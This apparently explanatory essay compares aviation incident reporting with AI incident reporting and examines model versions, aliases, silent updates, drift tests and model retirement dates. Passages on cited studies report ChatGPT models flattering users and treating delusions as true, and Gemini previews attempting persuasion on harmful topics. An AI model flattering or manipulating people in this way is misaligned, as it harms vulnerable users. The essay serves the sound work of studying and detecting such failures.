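# Learning from AI incidents when models are replaced or changed within months

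## How incident reports become lessons in aviation and in AI

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that people elsewhere can avoid them. Airlines, railways and hospitals all run such schemes. Much of their value comes from accumulating reports. Ten reports of pilots making the same wrong turn suggest a badly drawn chart, even though each report alone would look like one pilot's mistake.

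Since about 2020, researchers and governments have been building similar schemes to collect reports of incidents in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or nearly did. Learning from these incidents is harder than in aviation because AI companies withdraw models after months or a few years, and often alter them before then without changing the name, whereas airlines fly the same aircraft design for decades. Some people conclude that the aviation method cannot work for AI. Judging that claim requires knowing how the method works in aviation.

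### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots.

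The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began collecting safety reports in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. To encourage reporting, the FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports the event to NASA within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and ASRS passes any report of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. ASRS therefore deals almost entirely with events that did not become accidents.

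Anyone involved in aviation may file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022 and general aviation pilots 1,896, with smaller numbers from controllers, dispatchers and mechanics. Most reports now come through employers. NASA estimates in its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies the programme's paperwork, that airlines with their own reporting schemes forward about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports ASRS receives each year.

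Two analysts read each report within five working days. Analysts have at least ten years' experience as flight crew, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics (NASA, 2021). For every report they record a few basic facts, including the month, the place, the kind of event and the make and model of the aircraft (NASA, 2017). When several people describe the same event, such as both pilots and the controller, the analysts merge their accounts into one record.

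Less than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for users of the data. For these, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details, and then codes the event on a standard form. NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) is 16 pages long. It has fields for the aircraft's make and model, the phase of flight, the component involved and its manufacturer, and whether that component failed, malfunctioned, had a design problem or was operated wrongly. Another block covers human factors such as fatigue, confusion, distraction and time pressure. At the end, the analyst picks a single "primary problem". "Aircraft" is one of more than a dozen options, alongside airport, chart, procedure, staffing and weather.

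NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original report. Nobody can later recover a detail that the analyst neither coded nor left in the narrative, so the fields on the form determine which questions people can use the database to answer.

Coding reports lets analysts group similar events that happened years and thousands of miles apart. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, lists some of the searches that outsiders have requested. The NTSB asked for reports about aircraft moving on the ground at New York's JFK airport. The FAA asked for reports of two particular system failures on the Boeing 737, one of them in the automatic slats, which are movable panels along the front edge of the wing.

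Some groups of reports become ongoing studies. Since 2007, ASRS has collected reports of aircraft encountering wake vortices, the spinning air that another aircraft leaves behind it. Its analysts examine the spacing between the aircraft, their types, the runway layout and the strength of the encounter, and send the FAA quarterly summaries.

ASRS also issues alerts, which are quicker. If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, ASRS sends a de-identified notice to whoever has the authority to act, but it cannot order a correction. By April 2026, NASA had counted over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports.

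### What builds up around one aircraft type

An aircraft type is a design that a regulator has approved as a whole. Aeroplanes of the same type share their main structure and systems, apart from approved variations, so a fault in one is a reason to check the others. Consistent names help with this. In an order on aircraft make, model and series names, the FAA (2017) warned that different naming schemes lead organisations to identify the same aircraft differently and make it harder for them to share critical information.

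Airlines have flown the Boeing 737 since 1968, in several successive series, and that long service gave investigators more than one case from which to study its rudder. In March 1991 a United Airlines 737-200 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The NTSB closed its first inquiry in 1992 without finding a cause. On 8 September 1994 a USAir 737-300 approaching Pittsburgh suddenly rolled left, pitched nearly straight down and crashed, killing 132. Investigators were still working on that case six months later, when the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) went out to airlines. In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737-200 rolled without command near Richmond, Virginia, but the crew regained control and were able to describe what had happened.

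In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jammed hydraulic valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command in the Pittsburgh crash. It later revised its finding on the 1991 Colorado Springs crash to match, and the FAA ordered a redesign of the rudder controls. In the eight years between the Colorado Springs crash and the 1999 conclusion, airlines kept flying 737s with the same kind of valve. This left passengers at risk, but it also meant that each new event gave investigators more evidence about the same part.

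These were accident inquiries, which draw on wreckage and flight recorders, and ASRS reports are much thinner evidence. But in both, evidence accumulates across cases, which is why the FAA requested reports of slat failures on the 737.

### Why a pile of reports does not give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Exposure might be flights or hours flown for aircraft, and conversations for an AI chatbot. Counting failures without measuring exposure would miss the difference between twenty failures in a thousand flights and twenty in a million.

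Voluntary reports do not record exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which events could occur, and they count only some of the events. If *N* events occur over an exposure *E*, and people report a share *p* of them, the true rate is *N*/*E*. Even if *E* were known, the reports would give only *pN*/*E*, and nobody knows *p*. It varies with how serious the event seemed, whether the witness has heard of the reporting scheme, and how much the witness wants the scheme's protection from penalties.

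A change in the number of reports can have several causes. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic. Over the longer run, they have risen from about 400 a month in the early years to nearly 12,000, but no one reads this thirtyfold rise as an equal rise in danger. Monthly reports to a smaller scheme, which the Air Charter Safety Foundation runs for charter and business operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's possible explanations included the season and better safety, but it cautioned that employees might have been reporting less, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

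Estimating a rate for a whole population from part of it requires a probability sample, in which chance alone decides which cases are included and the odds are known. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains this for aviation surveys. Volunteers do not form such a sample. In *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 on the case for confidential reporting, NASA concedes that people sometimes treat ASRS reports as representative when they are not. The FAA also advises against using ASRS data to determine distributions or trends, and recommends using the data to identify hazards that deserve further analysis. Lessons from ASRS therefore mostly describe what can happen and how, while estimates of how often it happens have to come from other sources.

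### Incident reporting for AI

AI has no incident reporting system with the scale, legal protection and staff of expert readers that ASRS has, but it does have definitions of AI incidents and several public registers of them.

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms it lists are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard", so its definition of an incident excludes near misses and is narrower than the everyday one.

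The European Union's AI Act is narrower still. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies, chiefly the providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, must report, but only once harm has occurred. ASRS works in almost the opposite way, since it takes voluntary reports from individuals and excludes accidents.

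The best-known public register of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and holds more than a thousand incidents. Its editors gather published reports, mostly press articles, and group those about the same event under one number, much as ASRS analysts merge accounts. The OECD runs a monitor that searches news coverage automatically. Both registers depend on what journalists notice and choose to report, which favours dramatic incidents and well-known companies. Journalists are also seldom able to record which version of a model was running. Neither register has data on how much the systems are used, so neither can provide a failure rate.

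### The argument that AI changes too fast

The case against relying on incident reports for AI has three premises:

1. Learning from incidents requires repeated reports about the same thing.
2. AI versions change before such reports accumulate.
3. What people learn about one version does not hold for the next.

The conclusion is that incident reporting will teach less in AI than in aviation.

The argument needs all three premises. The first two imply only that no single version gathers enough reports to reveal its own pattern. Investigators could avoid this problem by pooling reports on several successive versions, which the third premise is meant to rule out. The conclusion is only comparative, so even if it is true, reporting could still teach a good deal about AI. The premises are not enough to support the stronger claim that rapid change prevents learning.

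Premise 1 fits the 737's rudder valve well, but it is a poor fit for much of ASRS's work because many of the lessons don't depend on the type of aircraft. One alert from 2023 concerned the holding pattern at the Gipper radio beacon, the loop that aircraft fly there while they wait. The FAA confirmed that a chart for pilots and one used by controllers disagreed about the direction of the pattern. The responding office said that it was advising the Chicago control centre and should have the charts corrected by 5 October. A pilot could have met that discrepancy in an airliner or a private jet, and comparing the two charts was enough to confirm it without a long series of reports.

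ASRS issued 1,556 alerts between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 23% were about aircraft systems, avionics and engines, and 29% were about airport facilities and lighting. In June 2026, 2 of 35 alerts were about aircraft and their equipment. Equipment problems also appear in a minority of reports to the ACSF scheme. AIN gives airframe problems as a factor in about 7% of those reports and engine problems in under 1%.

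The early history of ASRS is more informative than these percentages. Until 1995, according to the FAA, ASRS removed the aircraft's make and model from each report before entering it in the database. Analysts saw the type when they read the original and could issue an alert about it, but nobody could search the database by it. Yet NASA says ASRS played a key part, around 1979, in the evolution of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bars pilots from inessential talk and tasks during critical phases of flight. NASA is judging its own programme, and others contributed to both reforms, but neither lesson depends on knowing which aircraft the crew was flying.

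Repetition often matters in these cases too, but what repeats is something other than a machine. TWA 514 and the flight before it shared an approach procedure. In a report that NASA published in August 2026, a controller described a jet and a small aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro, New Jersey, and blamed the design of one approach that controllers had "been screaming" about for years. (NASA does not verify such accounts, and this one also suggests that repeated complaints do not always lead to a correction.) Premise 1 is more plausible if "the same thing" can be a runway approach, a chart or a habit of speech, but it then supports the conclusion much less, because such things can outlast any one model of aircraft.

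ASRS is probably an exaggerated example of the point, though, because NASA set it up with a particular concern for human performance, and mechanics sent only 289 of the 11,992 reports in June 2026. Regulators and manufacturers learn about faulty parts mainly from other sources, such as mandatory defect reports and accident investigations. Repeated events on the same design may be the only way to find a hidden fault inside the machine, such as the one in the rudder valve.

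How far the objection applies to AI depends on where AI faults lie. Some incidents start with the arrangements around a model, as when a company gives it access to files it did not need. But the model also does much of the reading and deciding, which in an aircraft is mostly left to the crew. Crews misread charts and mishear clearances in much the same way from one decade to the next, so lessons about those mistakes stay useful. With AI, a larger share of the lessons may concern the model, which the provider is about to replace.

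## What counts as a version of an AI model

Whether AI models change too fast for anyone to learn from their incidents depends partly on how people count versions. When a newspaper reports that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous advice, "ChatGPT" could mean a product that has existed since 2022, a line of models that OpenAI sold for a year, or the exact software that answered on one afternoon. These last for very different lengths of time and accumulate incident reports at very different rates.

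### Family, snapshot, alias and deployed system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A *snapshot* is one fixed set of weights with its own identifier, usually a dated one such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A *model family* is a product line, such as GPT-5, that covers several models and revisions. An *alias* is a name that stays the same while the provider points it at successive snapshots. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat in service from May 2024 while repeatedly replacing the model behind it.

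Versions of a model released under the same name can behave very differently. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, covered the March and May 2025 previews of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the full release from June. In some categories, including physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the June release attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the previews. An incident report that named only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would not show which of these versions was running.

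A reader also cannot always tell from a name whether it is an alias. Many snapshots have a date in their names and many aliases do not, but Anthropic has used undated identifiers for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 models. Even Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage and explain in another that identifiers of that generation always refer to the same snapshot.

The *deployed system* is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and software around it, and it is what the user interacts with. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that this whole system is the right thing to evaluate, since a fluent answer can be wrong because a document was out of date, or because the system retrieved the wrong memory or sent the question to too weak a model. The weights could be the same in all of these cases as in one where the answer was right.

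### The layers that can change

Providers can change each part of a deployed system separately, and the name the public sees mostly follows only one of them.

| Layer | What can change | Does the public name normally change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further or replaces it | A snapshot's identifier does. An alias or product name often does not |
| Numerical precision | A host stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run | No |
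| System prompt | The standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages | No |
| Safety classifiers | Separate programs that screen requests or answers | No |
| Retrieval | The documents or search results that the system hands to the model | No |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as running code | No |
| Routing | The rules that decide which model or server handles a request | No |
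| Product | The chat app, or the API through which developers' software sends requests | No. Both often carry the same family name |

Some providers announce changes to a model without renaming it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. The new version wrote shorter, more conversational answers and no longer had canvas, a tool that gave users a separate space for writing and code. Anyone who read the notes could tell when the model had changed.

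An app and an API from the same developer can also run different versions of a model. DeepSeek released a revision of its V4-Flash model, labelled 0731, that kept the preview version's architecture and size and repeated only post-training, the late stage that shapes how a model behaves with users. DeepSeek put the revision into the V4-Flash API but did not change the models in its app and website. The app also has components that a bare model lacks. DeepSeek's *Change Log* describes web search, file input, voice and safety measures working with the model to produce the app's conversations.

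Behaviour can even depend on how busy the system is. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system near its capacity limit may give the model less text, retrieve fewer documents or switch off a checking step. These changes could alter an answer, though they would not usually be called updates.

### Three hard cases

If a provider adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to discuss medication more freely, the deployed system is new even though the snapshot and its weights are unchanged. An investigator looking into a harmful answer about medication needs to distinguish the two, because a developer who uses the same snapshot with a different prompt may never see the failure. But the person who received the answer usually cannot see the prompt and can report little more than the product's name and the time.

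Two companies that serve a model under the same name may not be serving the same version. Together AI, which rents out access to other developers' models, states that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit number format. Groq serves the same model and does not disclose which format it uses. If the formats differ, the two hosts are computing with different numbers and, on a strict reading, serving different snapshots. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall, who collected these examples, found no public notice explaining a gap of about eleven months for one of Cohere's models. An incident report therefore needs to name the host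 as well as the model.

A router can switch models within a conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, as CIOL reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. A user could start with GPT-4o, mention suicide, and receive the next answer from GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but few people in distress will ask. The deployed system, including the router, is still a single version throughout such a conversation, but incident records have to identify the model snapshot for each message. If the router sent a message to the wrong model, the lesson concerns the router.

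Counting every change to any layer as a new version could settle all three cases. Some versions would then last only days and hardly any would receive two reports, so it would be nearly true by definition that versions change before reports accumulate. But consecutive versions might differ by only one sentence of a prompt, which makes it much less plausible that a lesson about one fails for the next. If a whole model family counts as one version, reports accumulate for longer, but the models under that name differ more. The argument that rapid change prevents learning looks stronger than it is if versions are defined narrowly to show that they are short-lived, then broadly to show that lessons stop applying.

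### What providers disclose

A *silent update* is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. The definition covers changes to filters and routing as well as to weights. OpenAI's May 2026 change to GPT-5.5 Instant was not a silent update, because OpenAI named the model and gave the date.

Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders could follow such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics including version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. One author answered every question from public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage, for a total of more than 270 evidence entries. The other author checked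 whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence had been scored similarly.

OpenAI received the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. The average was 16.4. The individual answers matter more for incident reporting than the totals do:

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
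| A documented way to stay on one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| The identity of the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to verify that the served system is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

(Two of the nine had no comparable chatbot.)

It can be unclear whether published test results apply to the model that people use, as with GPT-5. OpenAI's system card, a detailed safety document, reports results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not state which dated snapshot produced the results, so someone who observes a failure through the API cannot be sure that the published tests covered the same model. Anthropic came closest to resolving this problem. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states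 that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots.

Even when a model version has a precise name, users have to trust the provider to apply it correctly. The provider writes any dated identifier that appears in an API response, and nothing public confirms that the weights, prompt and filters behind it match those in the evaluation. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies that the study also examined, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if any of them change. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that exact labelling is feasible. A hash is more informative than a date, but users still have to trust Replicate to run the files it describes.

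DeepSeek's public notes list ten releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name at V4-Flash and announced that it would stop accepting the name on 24 July. A report that gives only the name "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of those releases. If the report also gives the date of the incident, an investigator can usually work out which release was involved from DeepSeek's notes. An alias is therefore compatible with good incident reporting if the provider publishes what it pointed to and when.

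Most providers' logs are less useful than this. Eight of the nine providers keep a change log, but these logs record launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. Outsiders who want to detect changes may also face legal obstacles, because six of the nine providers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking.

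The study measured disclosure, so it cannot show how often silent updates happen. A provider that scored zero may be serving exactly the system it evaluated. The scores also rest on one person's judgement. The co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore the providers, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The paper contains at least one error: it gives the number of providers that document behaviour changes as both four and three. These problems do not undermine the main result, because a deliberate search for counterexamples did not overturn the zeros.

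### Drift under an unchanged name

Researchers call a change in a model's behaviour over time *drift*. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to drift by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

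The details suggest that the fall came from something narrower than a loss of mathematical ability. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "not prime" would score 50%, and the June GPT-4 almost always gave that answer. It had also stopped writing out the steps, and its average response had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. This change would still break software that relied on the old behaviour, and a developer could have fixed the software only by knowing that the model no longer followed the instruction.

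Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. Their results show how much two versions of "GPT-4" can differ, which matters to anyone who files reports by family name. They do not show a snapshot changing, although people often cite them as evidence of silent updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for instance, describes the results on computer code as a decline without any version change.

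A more recent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), involves a true alias. It tested how readily ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. Another language model played a trusting user with conspiracy theories or signs of mania in 20-turn conversations. Graders marked each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In early October 2025 the team ran 14 of these conversations through the API under the name gpt-5-chat-latest and compared the results with a mid-August run of the same prompts under the same name.

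In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour by about ten to one, but by October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a change in the testing procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. GPT-5 itself graded the conversations for this comparison. Human graders, who scored only the October round, also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but by a smaller margin of about 2.6 to 1.

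Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can change dramatically while the model and version remain the same. Their own appendix suggests a less surprising explanation, that the model may have changed while its name stayed the same. OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. The likely cause is an update on 3 October, when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this cut undesirable responses by 65–80% on the company's own measure. Nobody has confirmed that the October tests reached the updated model, but the timing and the kind of change both fit.

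It is debatable whether that update was silent. OpenAI announced it on social media at the time and published the addendum on 27 October, but neither announcement named a snapshot. A developer using the alias could have learned that something had changed, but would still have had trouble telling which earlier test results no longer applied.

The same study also found large differences between the chat app and the API. For GPT-4o, the severity-weighted score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the app. The app also referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the gap was small and in the opposite direction. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the exact figures are uncertain. OpenAI says the two aliases the team used are for testing how the chat models behave, but differences as large as GPT-4o's make it harder to reproduce a ChatGPT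 incident through the API. The prompt, filters, tools, precision or routing could each explain these differences, and outsiders cannot tell which does.

### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same snapshot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If a user gets a good answer on Monday and a dangerous one on Tuesday, the provider may have updated the model, or the difference may be due to chance. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the provider can still replace the snapshot.

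Chishti and colleagues ran into this problem while testing Claude models through the web app, which shows no fixed version identifier. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a check on safe encoding the next. They suggest that the infrastructure had changed without notice, which is possible, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw answers vary between runs anyway. They acknowledge that new weights, new safety policies, serving changes and randomness can look the same from outside.

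A drift test first measures how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a null test, which compares two separate samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. A difference between an old and a new version counts as drift only if it is larger than this noise could plausibly produce.

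Take Kaplan's example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers appears to rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, that means 4 bad answers before and 9 after. The standard error of a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* answers, is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

The standard error here is about 0.36 percentage points, so the rise of 0.5 points is only 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in six. With 10,000 answers from each version, the standard error falls to 0.11 points, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the same rise. Incident reports tend to be about rare failures, which need large tests for this reason.

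The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to rewordings of the same question are not. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two topics, with six wordings of each, and calculated the error using the question, not the wording, as the unit. To check that the test picked up real changes, he then trained two small open models on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. The test detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation and relatively little from the AI judge that scored the answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

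One of Kaplan's results bears on what counts as a version. One of his two models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, it looked unchanged until 90% of the advice in its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Operators often adjust this setting to save money, so if an incident report omits it, investigators could test a configuration that hides the fault. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, in small models, so the size of this effect in commercial systems is unknown.

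Kaplan notes that, according to Chen and colleagues, repeating a question to the same version changed the answer 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% of the time for GPT-4. Between March and June 2023, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to one set of arithmetic problems changed, which is too many for ordinary variation to explain.

### A GPT-4o result that vanished and came back

A dated snapshot that changed without notice would be a worse problem than any an alias causes, because recording the exact identifier would no longer be enough to identify the model. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have detected such a change.

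Liu's experiment used GPT-4o as a judge. A second model answered questions using one of 11 styles of prompt, GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and a program raised the weight of styles that won and lowered the weight of styles that lost. (These weights are the program's odds of choosing each style and have nothing to do with the weights inside a model.) Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks would carry over to tasks about images. The measure was

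γ = ‖*w*(text→image) − *w*(image)‖ / ‖*w*(image)‖,

where *w*(image) is the set of weights the program reaches on image tasks alone and *w*(text→image) is the set it reaches after starting from text tasks. A γ of zero means that the two sets are identical.

In May 2026, eight runs of an experiment on the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gave an average γ of 1.18. Liu repeated the experiment in June with the same snapshot, and γ was exactly zero in all eight runs. He concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

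There are at least two other possible explanations. Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy service called api2d, which could have substituted another model or changed the settings while still reporting the model name Liu had requested. Or the verdicts may never have reached the program. The program picked styles at random and adjusted the weights after each win or loss, so a judge with new preferences should still have produced irregular, non-zero values. Eight exact zeros are easier to explain if the weights never changed, as would happen if requests failed or the replies came back in a format the program could not read. Other results in the study hint at the same kind of fault. Liu discarded as a data artefact one GPT-4o result in which both scores were 0.0, and 97% of the runs in which DeepSeek's model judged itself also gave zero.

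The strongest evidence against a lasting update by OpenAI comes from Liu's follow-up. On 27 June he ran the same named snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, with γ at 0.99 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. If updates explain these results, OpenAI must have changed the snapshot and changed it back within weeks. Liu calls this run an official API replication, but he also writes in the paper's limitations that he attempted none, so it is unclear whether any of the tests reached OpenAI directly.

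A silent update is possible, but a fault at the proxy or in the experiment would explain the evidence at least as well. Running the June test through both services on the same day would have distinguished a change at OpenAI from one at the proxy. As in the case of the two hosts, a snapshot identifier in an incident report is only as reliable as any intermediary it came through.

### When the fault is in the serving software

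In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers although nobody had retrained them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

On 5 August, Anthropic began misrouting about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user back to the same server. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

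On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip made Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 occasionally produce characters that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese in the middle of an English answer. The fault affected the models on Anthropic's own API but not on outside hosts.

The third fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed a deeper error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic confirmed that this error affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The models differ in size and generation but shared the faulty code, so investigators who sorted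 complaints strictly by snapshot would have had difficulty seeing the connection.

This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check the figures. But most of it reflects badly on the company, which gives it some credibility, and it explains why learning from the complaints took so long. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of dissatisfaction. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

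Anthropic credits users' descriptions of specific changes with helping it isolate the faults. Reports that also gave the date and host would probably have helped more. Sorting complaints about stray Thai characters by date and host would have shown that they started on 25 August and clustered on Anthropic's own API, which suggests a problem with its servers rather than the model weights. Sorted by model name alone, the same complaints would have looked like three Claude models getting worse at once.

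## How long versions last and how much evidence each gathers

Sorting complaints by date and host helps only if people file enough complaints about a version before its provider replaces it. That depends on how long the version stays in use, how heavily people use it and how many of its failures they report.

### Leading, default and retired models

People who say that AI models last only a few months may mean how long a model is the best available, how long it is a provider's default, or how long the provider serves it at all. These periods can differ by more than a year for the same model.

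Models lead the field only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It released five other general-purpose models in between, not counting specialised and smaller versions, according to endoflife.date, a public list of software support dates. The gaps between releases ranged from 29 to 97 days, with a median of about 66. If each model was better than the last, each led at most until the next one came out, and a rival company's model could have overtaken it sooner.

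A model that has lost the lead still answers questions and can fail. Losing its place as the default matters more for incidents, because everyone who never changes the setting then moves to another model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers because its users were so devoted to it. OpenAI removed it from the app again on 13 February 2026. Just before then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to the company's figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). At that rate, GPT-4o would take about a thousand days to get as much use as a model used by everyone gets in one day.

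A model can remain available through the API after it leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-5.1's removal from ChatGPT to 11 March 2026, which was 119 days after its release. Developers can use it through the API until 1 April 2027, almost 17 months after release. Someone who received a dangerous answer from GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT therefore had at most four months to repeat the question there.

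The table gives the time from release to retirement for several models.

| Model | Release | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | About 4 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
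| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months |

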